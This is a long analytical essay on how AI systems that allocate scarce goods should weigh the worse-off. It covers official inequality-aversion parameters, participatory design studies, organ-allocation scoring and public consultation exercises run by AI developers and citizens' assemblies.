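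The Green Book is much more open than Sidgwick's secret utilitarian, since anybody can read its formula, but a reader might still miss the ethics in it. According to Freeman and Groom, the Treasury essentially takes the government's objective to be the sum of people's well-being, with future well-being discounted. In the terms used here, that means ε = 0. Poorer households get extra weight only because money is worth less to the rich, and a person who is badly off for some other reason gets none. Many people would object to this if someone explained it to them plainly, but they are unlikely to notice it in an exponent of 1.3 that the Treasury describes as an estimate.

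A health ministry could easily repeat this by publishing "ε = 1" in a technical annex for a system that ranks patients. To answer Williams's objection, it would have to state that it had decided to prioritize sicker patients, estimate how many healthier patients would wait longer as a result, and explain why it thought this fair. People could then dispute the decision as well as the arithmetic.

### An official value inside an AI system

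A developer who wanted to follow the Treasury's framework would first have to know whether its system measures outcomes in income or in well-being. If the figures in the three-plan example were incomes, plan B would rank first under every exponent in the table above. If they were units of well-being, plan A would rank first under the Treasury's sum, leaving the third person with 1 instead of 3. The framework can therefore support either plan, depending on which scale the developer chooses.

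HM Treasury applies its elasticity only to money. Its February guidance discounts future health at just 1.5% a year because a year of life does not lose value as people get richer. An official elasticity therefore cannot be used to guide a system that allocates operations or school places. Freeman and Groom would end the separate health rate by first converting health into money at a price that rises with incomes. This would make the guidance more uniform, but the outcome would then depend on the price of health, which somebody would also have to set.

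Even for money, a developer could not copy the weights directly into a system's objective, because they suit only small changes in income. Say the median income is £30,000 and a household on £15,000 receives another £15,000. At the household's starting weight of 2.46, the gain counts as about £36,900. But the household gets richer as the money arrives, so each further pound should count for slightly less. Adding up the pounds one at a time with the same exponent gives about £23,100. A minister looking at one modest project can ignore this difference, but a system that makes thousands of payments to the same households would need the exponent itself and each household's current income.

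The weights also apply to groups. If three households have incomes of a quarter, half and all of the national median, the group's median income gives a weight of 2.46. The households' own weights are 6.06, 2.46 and 1, which average 3.18, so the group weight understates the value of giving each household the same amount. Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury reconsider how it constructs the weights. An AI system may have data on each household and could avoid the problem, with some loss of privacy.

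A bigger difference is that official weights inform advice to ministers, who see a project's weighted and unweighted totals, can ask why they differ, and may reject both. A system that ranks housing applicants acts on the ranking, and nobody compares the weighted and unweighted results for each applicant. An authority could partly restore that comparison by requiring the deployer to run a month of past cases at the official ε and again at ε = 0, and to publish which groups gain and lose. It could require this before release, when a Green Book appraisal would happen, and again once the system was in use. It could also concentrate on systems that allocate scarce and important goods, in line with the Treasury's rule that the effort should match the stakes.

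Changes of government would cause practical trouble as well. An American agency that trained a system in 2024 with the 2023 weights would have had to retrain or replace it a year later. A parameter-conditioned policy, which takes ε as an input, would make the change much easier, as long as the developer had tested it at the new value. It would also let one product follow different rules in different countries. But a minister could then change the setting in an afternoon, without much public notice. The British procedure, which includes an outside review that the government must publish before it responds, took most of a year, and some of that delay would be worth keeping for ε.

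Finally, the authority may have an interest in the result, as the Home Office arguably did in the police case. A health ministry that sets ε for hospital scheduling also pays for the hospitals, and may prefer whichever value shortens the average waiting list before an election. The Treasury's arrangement gives some protection, because outsiders control the text of the advice and the government must reject it publicly if it disagrees. The protection is weaker when the same department commissions the review, selects the observers and decides which recommendations to adopt.

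## The case for letting affected people shape the objective

Voters choose the government that sets an official value of ε, but most of them may never depend on the system that uses it. People waiting for a transplant or a food parcel do depend on it, yet its operators usually ask them only what they need. Supporters of participation want these people to help decide what the system should aim for, including how far it should favour the worse-off.

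One reason to let affected people shape the objective is that they care about more than their own share. A tenant may accept a longer wait so that a family with a leaking roof goes first, but can't say so on a form that covers only the tenant's own repairs. Affected people also know things officials don't, such as how much a missed delivery harms a small food pantry. And they may be more willing to accept an unwelcome result under a rule they helped make. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) describes local governments as critical to building this kind of trust because they are closest to citizens.

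The obvious worry is that affected people will favor themselves. They usually know their own position, and in most of the harvesting experiments described earlier, people who knew their position were less likely to choose to help the worst-off.

### Adding people's dislike of inequality to the sum

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, give the idea a mathematical form. Ordinarily a designer asks people how much they value each item to be divided, then maximises the sum of everybody's benefit. In the participatory version, people also report how much they mind having less than others (a rate a) and how much they mind having more (a rate b). Each person then gets a score:

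score = own benefit − a × average shortfall − b × average lead

The shortfall is how far a person is behind someone better off, and the lead is how far they are ahead of someone worse off. Both are averaged over everyone else in the group. The designer maximises the plain sum of the scores, with ε = 0, so all the concern about inequality comes from what people report.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a machine, and there are two blocks of time to divide. Ann values the first block at 10 and the second at 6, while Ben values them at 4 and 5. The standard rule gives Ann both blocks, because she values each of them more. Now suppose both report a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. While Ann is ahead, each unit of the gap between them lowers her score by 0.1 and his by 0.2, or 0.3 in total. Giving Ben the second block lowers the sum of benefits by 1 but narrows the gap by 11, which reduces the total penalty by 3.3,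 so he gets that block. Giving him the first block as well would lower their combined score.

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, standard rule | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Benefit, participatory rule | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Score, standard rule | 14.4 | −3.2 | 11.2 |
| Score, participatory rule | 9.5 | 4.0 | 13.5 |

Shirali and colleagues compare the two rules with three measures. The loss is the fall in total benefits, which is 1 here. The gain is the rise in total scores, which is 2.3. The individual trade-off is the largest factor by which anyone's benefit shrinks, which is 1.6 because Ann's benefit falls from 16 to 10.

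Ann does worse even by her own score, which falls from 14.4 to 9.5. She dislikes being ahead, but not enough to give up the second block willingly. So a rule people help shape can still produce a result some of them oppose.

A power mean would choose the same division at any ε between about 0.26 and 1.3. In this case, the two reports therefore have roughly the same effect as choosing ε, and neither person needs to understand exponents.

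But Ben can gain by exaggerating. If he reports a = 0.4 instead of 0.2, the rule also gives him part of the first block, until both have 6.43. A power mean would choose that division only at the max-min setting. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to get truthful reports, but acknowledge that approaches like theirs may be vulnerable to manipulation.

There is also a moral objection to counting such reports at all. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a fair count should leave out people's preferences about what others get, since these let one person's attitudes reduce another's share. The formula avoids the worst cases because a person's dislike depends on the size of a gap and not on who is ahead, so nobody can use it to report a dislike of a particular neighbour. But Ben's resentment of Ann's lead still counts against her, and counts twice as much as her own discomfort.

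### What the group and one person can lose

The main results show that the loss grows at most in proportion to the rates people report, and that this limit does not depend on the number of people. In a large group where everybody reports 0.2 and 0.1, the participatory rule loses at most about 46% of the standard total, which is still a lot. With rates a tenth as large, the limit is about 6%, so the claim that participation loses little efficiency holds only when people mind inequality slightly.

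The typical loss should be well below this limit. When people's tastes are independent and enough people can share each item, the expected loss grows with the square of the rates, so halving the rates cuts it to about a quarter. Other fairness rules have no such limit. If a designer guarantees everyone a proportional share, the worst-case loss approaches the whole total as the group grows.

One person's loss has no such limit. Suppose ten people divide ten items. The first person values every item at 1. Each of the other nine values only one item, different for each person, at 0.99. The standard rule gives the first person everything, for a total of 10. With the same rates as before, the participatory rule gives everybody one item, and the total falls only to 9.91. The gain is about 32 times the loss, but the first person's benefit drops from 10 to 1. With a thousand people and a thousand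 items, it would drop from 1,000 to 1.

Shirali and colleagues reply that the fault in such cases usually lies with the standard rule, which gave nearly everything to one person because of a tiny difference in how much people valued it. This is convincing for the ten items, but it would be less convincing if the person who lost most had a special need. A patient might require more treatment than others to get the same relief, for example, and the formula treats all benefits alike.

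The designer also keeps a good deal of control, because somebody has to decide which concerns people may report, how to combine them into a score, and whether to add up the scores. People can have clear views on these earlier decisions. In *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021), participants ranked five ways to measure how much a voter benefits from the projects a city funds. When the measure was to be added up across voters, everybody ranked either an all-or-nothing measure or a simple count of projects first, rather than one of the three more elaborate measures. But the researchers wrote all five, so the result can't show whether people would have preferred a different one.

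Most people also probably couldn't report a rate such as 0.2. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) suggests asking about a choice instead. A company expects a million sessions a week on its website, 95% of them from the richer half of users. It could change the split to 70/30, but would have fewer sessions overall. Respondents state the lowest total they would accept for that change. Under the power mean, a minimum of 900,000 implies an ε of about 0.22, and a minimum of 476,000 implies an ε of 1. Respondents are asked to imagine that they run the company, but one could equally put the question to the users in each half.

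### Food donations in Pittsburgh

The most thorough trial was at 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to shelters and food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, sometimes more than a hundred times a day. They often chose whichever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping people connected with the charity design an algorithm to recommend recipients (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

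There were 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple taking part together) and six donors. They worked through these steps:

1. Each participant chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and other factors. The researchers had drawn these factors from earlier interviews.
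2. A program fitted a model to each participant's choices.
3. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor.
4. The 15 who stayed to the end picked whichever version represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings with a Borda count.

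A member of staff would then see the top twelve recipients and make the final choice.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what staff had actually done.

| | Staff decisions | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is complete equality, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients with the fewest donations | about 5% | about 20% |
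| Typical poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Typical distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on both equality and distance, so spreading the donations more evenly did not require longer drives. The test doesn't show that participation caused the improvement, because it compares a deliberate rule with hurried decisions. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index, 32, though it didn't favour poorer areas. A fairer test would have compared the participants' algorithm with one the staff designed alone.

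There are signs that the two would have differed. Staff models gave much more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups' models spread the weight more evenly, giving relatively more to poverty and access to food. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that many didn't.

How people were asked also affected their answers. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote a scoring rule, but favoured short journeys when she chose between paired options, because the pairs made her think of daily operations. She kept the model based on the pairs. It is hard to say which was her real view. The researchers offered both methods but could have offered only one, and participants rarely notice the power that comes with choosing how to ask.

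The people who eat the food had no part in the process. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who seldom know where the food comes from, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave 46% to the charity's three employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, so the closest representatives of the people who eat the food had about half as much say as the charity's staff. Nearly all the participants were white, which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues meant to correct in later work by recruiting more widely.

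All the participants said that being included made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer, and eight became more sympathetic towards the charity. This effect worries critics of token participation, because an organisation could gain the same goodwill from a consultation that changed nothing. Shirali and colleagues cite a warning by Mona Sloane and others about "participation wash", in which designers boast of participation that was insincere or that people never agreed to. In Pittsburgh, however, the participants' models determined the recommendations, and they could see how each group had ranked each recipient. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, which suggests that the process also informed people.

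It is less clear how much of this lasted. Food Rescue Hero, which provides software for food-rescue groups, says in *People Over Algorithms* that it suggests recipients partly by how long they have gone without a donation. The Pittsburgh models also used that factor, but Food Rescue Hero could have kept it without using the votes that set its weight.

### Whose kidney comes first

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked members of the public how to break the ties.

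First they asked 100 people to name characteristics that should and should not count. People most often named age, health-related behaviour and general health. This partly answers the complaint that designers frame the options, because the respondents suggested the characteristics themselves. But the instructions had given age as an example, and 80 people then named it.

A second group of 289 people chose between imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had no other serious illness or had skin cancer in remission. They chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94% of that patient's comparisons and the old, heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6%. Freedman and colleagues turned the choices into scores, which ranged from 1 for the first of these two patients to 0.003 for the second. The scores reflect how often people prefer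 one patient to another. They don't mean that one life is worth hundreds of others, so the researchers used them only to break ties and never to reduce the number of transplants.

In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients got a match both with and without the scores. With the scores, however, the highest-scoring type of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order made very little difference.

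So the public's views would have changed who got a kidney, but not in favour of the worst-off. An older patient with a history of cancer would have waited longer. This matters for people who support participation because they expect it to raise ε.

The respondents were also paid online workers, not patients or donors. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of the method and say that real use would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. They admit that the right mix isn't obvious, since medical training is little help with questions such as how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

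### A public ranking exercise for donated lungs

The United States has gone further with lungs. In 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules for sharing organs, switched to "continuous distribution", which gives every candidate a score out of 100 for each available organ. The published weights show how many points each consideration can add. The closest equivalent to ε is the balance between medical urgency, which favours the people most likely to die while waiting, and survival after the transplant, which favours the people who will benefit most from it.

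According to UNOS, the contractor that ran the network, two methods informed the weights. Analysts first fitted a model to thousands of past allocations to estimate the preferences built into the old rules. Then the lung committee and the wider community each did an exercise called the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare considerations two at a time and a formula turns their answers into weights.

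According to OPTN (2020), nearly 200 people took part in the community exercise between August and October 2020. Hospital professionals made up 44% of them. The patient group had 57 people, but most had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Only about ten were waiting for an organ or related to someone who was. Many in this group lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. Staff answered that informed participants mattered more than a very large sample.

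| | Old rules | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Score from 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on placement efficiency (mostly short distances) | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Weight on being a child | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Urgency, as a share of the weight on urgency and survival together | 67% | about 75% | 56% or less | 50% | 50% |

The rest of the 2023 score was 25% each for urgency and survival, 15% for biological features that make a match difficult, and 5% for people who had donated an organ.

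The first two rows don't show whether the public had any influence, because the committee already agreed with it. The last row is better evidence, since the committee wanted to give urgency much more weight than survival, while the community weighted them about equally, as did the final score. After the exercise, staff asked committee members to compare their answers with the community's and sometimes to argue for the view they opposed. The committee repeated the exercise that October. One attendee suggested that respondents had been thinking about long-term survival, whereas the planned score counted only the first year; the final score counts five years.

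This is reasonable evidence that participation changed the result, though doctors and officials also had their own reasons to want a longer measure. As with kidneys, the change gave less priority to the sickest people than the experts had proposed.

Results under the new score were mostly good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of early studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no fall in short-term survival. But patients with blood type O remained at a disadvantage, organs travelled further, and organisations that place organs skipped the official ranking more often.

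### The emergency change

In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network reported that this skipping had increased since the new score came in. The lung committee met on November 17 to review simulations of possible changes (agenda in OPTN, 2025). The members, who included elected transplant recipients, unanimously opposed moving points from medical considerations to efficiency, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*. They feared that more of the sickest candidates would die waiting. Three days later the network's board approved the change anyway, as an emergency measure.

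OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes it as an increase in the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15%, with proportional cuts elsewhere. The board also replaced the scale that converts distance into points, which had a larger effect that isn't visible in the published weights. Between two otherwise identical candidates, one 100 nautical miles from the donor and the other 1,000, the nearer one led by 1.7 points under the old formulas. The higher weight alone would have raised the lead to 2.5 points, but with the new scale it is 9.5. To overcome that lead, the distant candidate needs an advantage in urgency equal to 40% of the full range, compared with about 7% before.

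The board had a serious argument that a slightly worse ranking that organisations follow could be better than a good one they skip, because weights have no effect when organisations ignore the ranking they produce. NATCO, which represents transplant coordinators, supported the change in its comments to the OPTN, mainly because shorter journeys make organs easier to place, but noted that some coastal hospitals might do fewer transplants. Vanderbilt Transplant Center replied that skipping had already declined without the change, and that nobody had shown that the score caused the skipping.

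Patients had no chance to comment before the vote. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to the authorities calling for decisions that involve patients as well as experts. The new lung allocation rule took effect in May 2026, and the public could comment only afterward, until July 3. Shortly before the deadline, nearly 350 people had sent objections through the foundation's website, many of them using the same template.

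The objection that people take part only once has some force here, because the 2020 exercise helped to set the weights but gave participants no say over later revisions. But it left a public record, which let objectors point to the exact number that had changed. The emergency measure also expires twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it, so the comments could still influence what follows.

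An organisation that wants its consultation to influence its decisions can state beforehand which results would change its plan, and can promise to consult again before anyone alters the weights. For a system with an adjustable ε, that promise would also have to cover changes to the scale used to measure outcomes, because the lung board changed more by revising a scale than by raising a weight.

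## The case for a vote or a citizens' assembly

A lung-allocation score affects a limited group of patients, whom a committee can find and consult. A general-purpose assistant, or a system that schedules hospital appointments for a whole country, affects nearly everyone. Supporters of a vote or an assembly therefore think the public should choose the distributive principle itself. General elections do this badly, because people vote for a party for many reasons and may find no party that disagrees about the number, as with the British exponent of 1.3. A referendum or large survey could put the principle to everybody. A citizens' assembly would put it to a small group, drawn by lot to resemble the population, which hears evidence and deliberates before deciding.

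The public can also vote on a principle before anyone knows who will gain from it. Harsanyi and Rawls both argued that a fair principle is one people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy. Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average (ε = 0), and Rawls expected them to make the worst-off as well off as possible (max-min). Researchers have since studied what people actually choose.

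### Choosing without knowing one's position

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report 98 experiments with groups of five students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students read about four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. They then had to pass a test on them. In the basic version, each student practised individually by choosing principles and drawing a slip from a bag, which assigned them to an income class and fixed their pay.

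The group then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and could propose others. If all five agreed in a secret ballot, the experimenters used their principle to select an income distribution and gave each student a random place in it. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 agreed. Across all the experiments, 81 groups chose a principle, and 63 of them (78%) chose the average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average, and only one chose the highest minimum. Many students said they didn't want anyone to starve, but they worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work. They also disliked any cap on what they might earn.

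No single ε represents the view of someone who wants a guaranteed income floor, because no power mean ranks incomes the way a floor rule does. Suppose the floor is $10,000 and there are two people. Under the floor rule, incomes of $10,000 and $30,000 are better than incomes of $19,000 and $20,000, because their average is $500 higher. But incomes of $10,000 and $11,000 are better than incomes of $9,900 and $100,000, although the richer person loses $89,000 so that the poorer one can gain $100. A power mean gives the first ranking only if ε is below about 0.2, and the second only if ε is above about 18.

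If most of the public thinks like these students, it would be a mistake to ask people to pick a value of ε, and an assembly should be free to reject the whole family of power means. A developer could still carry out that decision by maximising the average subject to a floor, as Wojtowicz and colleagues propose.

But the experiments don't show that people would reject a moderate ε. None of the four principles gave extra weight to the poor across the whole range of incomes, so a group that wanted such a principle would have had to invent it during the discussion. The floor may have won partly because it was the most attractive compromise on offer.

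Choosing a floor also means choosing its level. Groups at the three North American universities set average floors between $10,269 and $11,272 a year, slightly above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as the poverty level. Polish groups set an average of $19,733. Students in the two regions also differed in age, in how they paid for university and in how much they thought income depended on luck. Yet under the same basic conditions, nine of the 12 Polish groups that reached a decision and all 14 North American groups chose a floor. So the preference for a floor seems fairly robust, at least among students, but the level they choose doesn't.

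Weidinger and colleagues asked a similar question about an AI assistant in the harvesting studies described earlier. In a study of 890 people, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high among people behind the veil, who did not yet know their position, as among people who knew it. In an interactive version with 891 people, the odds were 2.2 times as high. About two-thirds of those who chose to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept to that choice when they later stood to lose from it, compared with 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest.

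Weidinger and colleagues think people behind the veil reason more about fairness. In their first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. But participants explained their choices afterwards, and people who have just chosen to help the worst-off are likely to call that fair. The veil also had an effect when participants knew that the other members of their group were computer programs, which they presumably owed nothing.

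Most of the people behind this veil chose to help the worst-off, whereas only one of the 81 student groups chose to maximise the lowest income. The options each study offered probably explain much of the difference. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and they suggest testing a floor in future work. People who rejected the largest total harvest may have wanted a floor too.

### Training a system to win votes

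In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used votes to design a rule instead of choosing one from a list. Most of them worked at the AI company DeepMind. Their experiment was based on an investment game for four players. In each round, one "head" player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same number, from 2 to 10 depending on the group. Each player secretly chooses how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% and is then divided among the players by a rule. If the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so everyone is tempted to keep their coins and benefit from what the others put in.

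Koster and colleagues developed their rule in five steps:

1. They recorded people playing the game and voting between rules.
2. They trained neural networks on these records to contribute and vote as people do.
3. A reinforcement-learning system tried out rules on the virtual players and adjusted its own rule to win more of their votes.
4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money.
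5. The researchers added the new records to the old ones and repeated the process.

Each rule's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

The table shows the three standard alternatives. Suppose the head player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while each of the other players has 2 coins and contributes both. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

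| Rival rule | Head player gets | Each other player gets | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| 1.6 times one's own contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The learned rule resembles the last of these, but returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4% of the vote against that alternative, which was no reliable advantage. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the learned rule to these human referees by 63.3% to 36.7%.

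Like the students' floor, this rule doesn't fit the power mean well. A power mean depends only on how many coins people end up with, so it could justify punishing free riders only as a way to raise contributions. Voters may also have thought that free riders deserved punishment. We can't tell the two motives apart from the votes, but a public that cares about what people deserve may want an AI system to consider how people came to be badly off, which ε doesn't reflect.

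Optimising for votes can also harm a minority. Koster and colleagues trained a second rule on virtual players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal groups, it paid the fund mainly to the majority of three and gave little to the head player. When people played under it, the head player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less, so 57.2% of voters preferred the first rule.

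The majority treated the head player better because it needed that player's coins. A patient with a rare disease or a tenant in poor health has nothing comparable to withhold. If the three people in the earlier example voted out of self-interest, plan A (10, 8, 1) would beat plan B (7, 6, 3) and plan C (4, 4, 4) by two votes to one. A plan that gave them 10.1, 8.1 and 0 would beat plan A by the same margin, although it has a lower total and scores lower at every ε.

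Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game, where the poor always outnumber the rich, and suggest building protection for minorities into what the system maximises. Somebody would then have to decide how much protection to give, which is close to the question the vote was supposed to settle. It helps if people vote on a principle before they know how well off they will be, but in a real population many already know.

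### What developers have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, made an early attempt to get public input on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults, selected to match the population by age, gender, income and region, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. After removing duplicates and unusable statements, the researchers had 275 left.

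The researchers selected statements by their support in two opinion groups, rather than by overall popularity. A program sorted participants into the groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 30% in the other scored 0.27, while one with 75% in both scored 0.56. The cut-off was about 0.72, equivalent to 85% agreement in both groups.

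Ranking statements by this product gives the same order as ranking them by a power mean at ε = 1, with each group's approval rate as its outcome. The researchers therefore adopted a degree of inequality aversion between opinion groups, although they didn't present it that way.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly unfair, because the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. But this protection covers only the groups the program identifies, so a small minority whose members vote with a larger group on most statements has no veto.

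"The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", an example supplied by the researchers, was the reported statement that came closest to addressing distribution. People could agree or disagree with it, but not say how much others should give up for those communities. Huang and colleagues didn't ask how to trade one principle off against another, and left that to the model. A method that selects for broad agreement would probably have dropped any specific trade-off, because somebody loses from it.

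The chosen statements were used to train a research model and did not bind Anthropic. Huang and colleagues compared this model with one trained in the same way on Anthropic's own principles. The two did about equally well at language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's statements showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. So public input need not make a model less capable, though we can infer little from a bias test about whose gains the model would favour.

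Two years later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) consulted people more widely. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible replies to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI also used a model to rank the replies by the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI did not list dividing benefits between people among the areas of disagreement.

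OpenAI kept the final decision. After an internal review, its staff adopted some proposed changes, deferred others and rejected the rest, without checking the final wording with participants. Changes to the most fundamental rules were less likely to succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing trade-offs, which seriously limits what anyone can learn about ε from their judgements.

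In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, PayPal, DoorDash, Oracle and Cohere took part in a more deliberative exercise run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how to use AI agents and where they were most valuable. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, lists the competing values as convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight. All of these can matter to a single user, so a system could balance them well and still treat different people unequally. The Stanford lab presents the results as public views that companies can use in developing products, so participants can influence those decisions but have no authority over them.

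### Assemblies outside the companies

Other organisers have asked about public policy instead of a company's products. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms. The poll included 202 people from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups that let researchers compare opinions with and without deliberation. The subject is close to ε because these algorithms help decide who gets what, but participants considered how to regulate them, not how much priority to give the worse-off.

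In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. It called for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In November 2025, an assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals. It started from the general question of what role society wants AI to play, and its organisers wanted to inform public debate. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the proposals alongside a survey of 734 residents.

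In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents discussed how their local government should use AI, including its bias, its accuracy and how it could make services more efficient. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. A county could apply such recommendations to the systems it buys, but they would not require a developer to change a model for everyone else.

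In all these exercises, participants gave advice that the developer or government could decline, and no organiser made the weight given to worse-off people the main question. The exercises show that ordinary people will spend time on rules for AI, but not what they would decide about ε. To find out, an organiser could give an assembly several plans for a hospital, say who would wait longer under each, and ask members which they preferred and why. If their answers implied different values of ε, the organiser would still need a way to combine them, such as the median or mean.

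### Time and cost

Members of the Snohomish assembly each spent more than 25 hours on it over three weekends, for a total of more than 1,000 hours. Nobody could organise that for every AI system, let alone every new version. But one assembly could decide for a whole class of systems, such as those that schedule hospital treatment, and leave developers to work out how to apply its decision to each model.

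Online voting takes less effort. Participants in the Anthropic experiment cast about 38 votes each on average. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results suggest that groups may be less likely to agree when discussion is cut short. The only groups that failed to agree were seven of the 19 in Warsaw, where the organisers asked for a vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock. In North America, groups could carry on after a deadlock, and all of them agreed.

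The organisers also need to decide beforehand what happens if an assembly can't agree. Snohomish County can do without the proposals that its assembly did not approve, but a system that ranks patients must use some value for the parameter. Without a rule for deadlock, the developer's default would remain in place, and anyone who preferred it would have a reason to block agreement.

### Framing and expertise

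The wording of a question can change the answer. Moving from plan A to plan B can be accurately described as a change that "triples what the worst-off person gets" or as one that "takes 5 units from two people to give 2 to a third". *Biases in choices about fairness* (Michaelson, 2015) found that several known biases in decisions about risk also affect choices about fair distribution. In the harvesting studies, the veil had no clear effect when Weidinger and colleagues labelled the principles "A" and "B" and showed only charts of the results.

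Whoever writes the question therefore has some power over the result, and may be the same developer whose power the assembly was meant to limit. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to guard against this by varying their experiments. Some groups divided losses from a $40 credit instead of gains, some practised with larger differences in pay, and some read instructions that never mentioned justice. An assembly's organisers could give different members different wordings and publish the results for each. If the preferred plan changed with the wording, they would know not to treat the answer as a settled public view. Letting members add options also helps, though few would think of a power mean unprompted.

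Lack of expertise is a harder problem if members have to choose an exponent. Weidinger and colleagues used only two simple principles, but still excluded 407 of their 2,508 participants (16%) from the analysis for getting at least one comprehension question wrong. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Such exclusions make the data cleaner but the sample less representative, and may remove some of the people an automated system would affect most. An assembly has time to explain the choice to people who don't understand it at first, instead of excluding them.

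Assembly members don't need to understand exponents to judge what a rule does. In Koster and colleagues' experiment, people with an hour's training designed less popular rules than the learning system did, but ordinary players could say which rule they preferred after playing ten rounds under each. Similarly, engineers could prepare a few policies for an assembly, members would see what each did in a set of realistic cases, and experts would answer questions about the predictions. The experts would need no special say in the moral choice, though they could still influence it by choosing the cases.

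### National boundaries

Americans wrote the rules in the Anthropic experiment, but people in many countries use AI models. OpenAI's participants came from more countries, but they had to read English. Where participants come from matters if countries disagree, and the Polish students set a floor about 80% higher than the North Americans did. If that difference reflects their countries rather than just those students, people in different countries may agree on the kind of rule but not on how high to set the floor.

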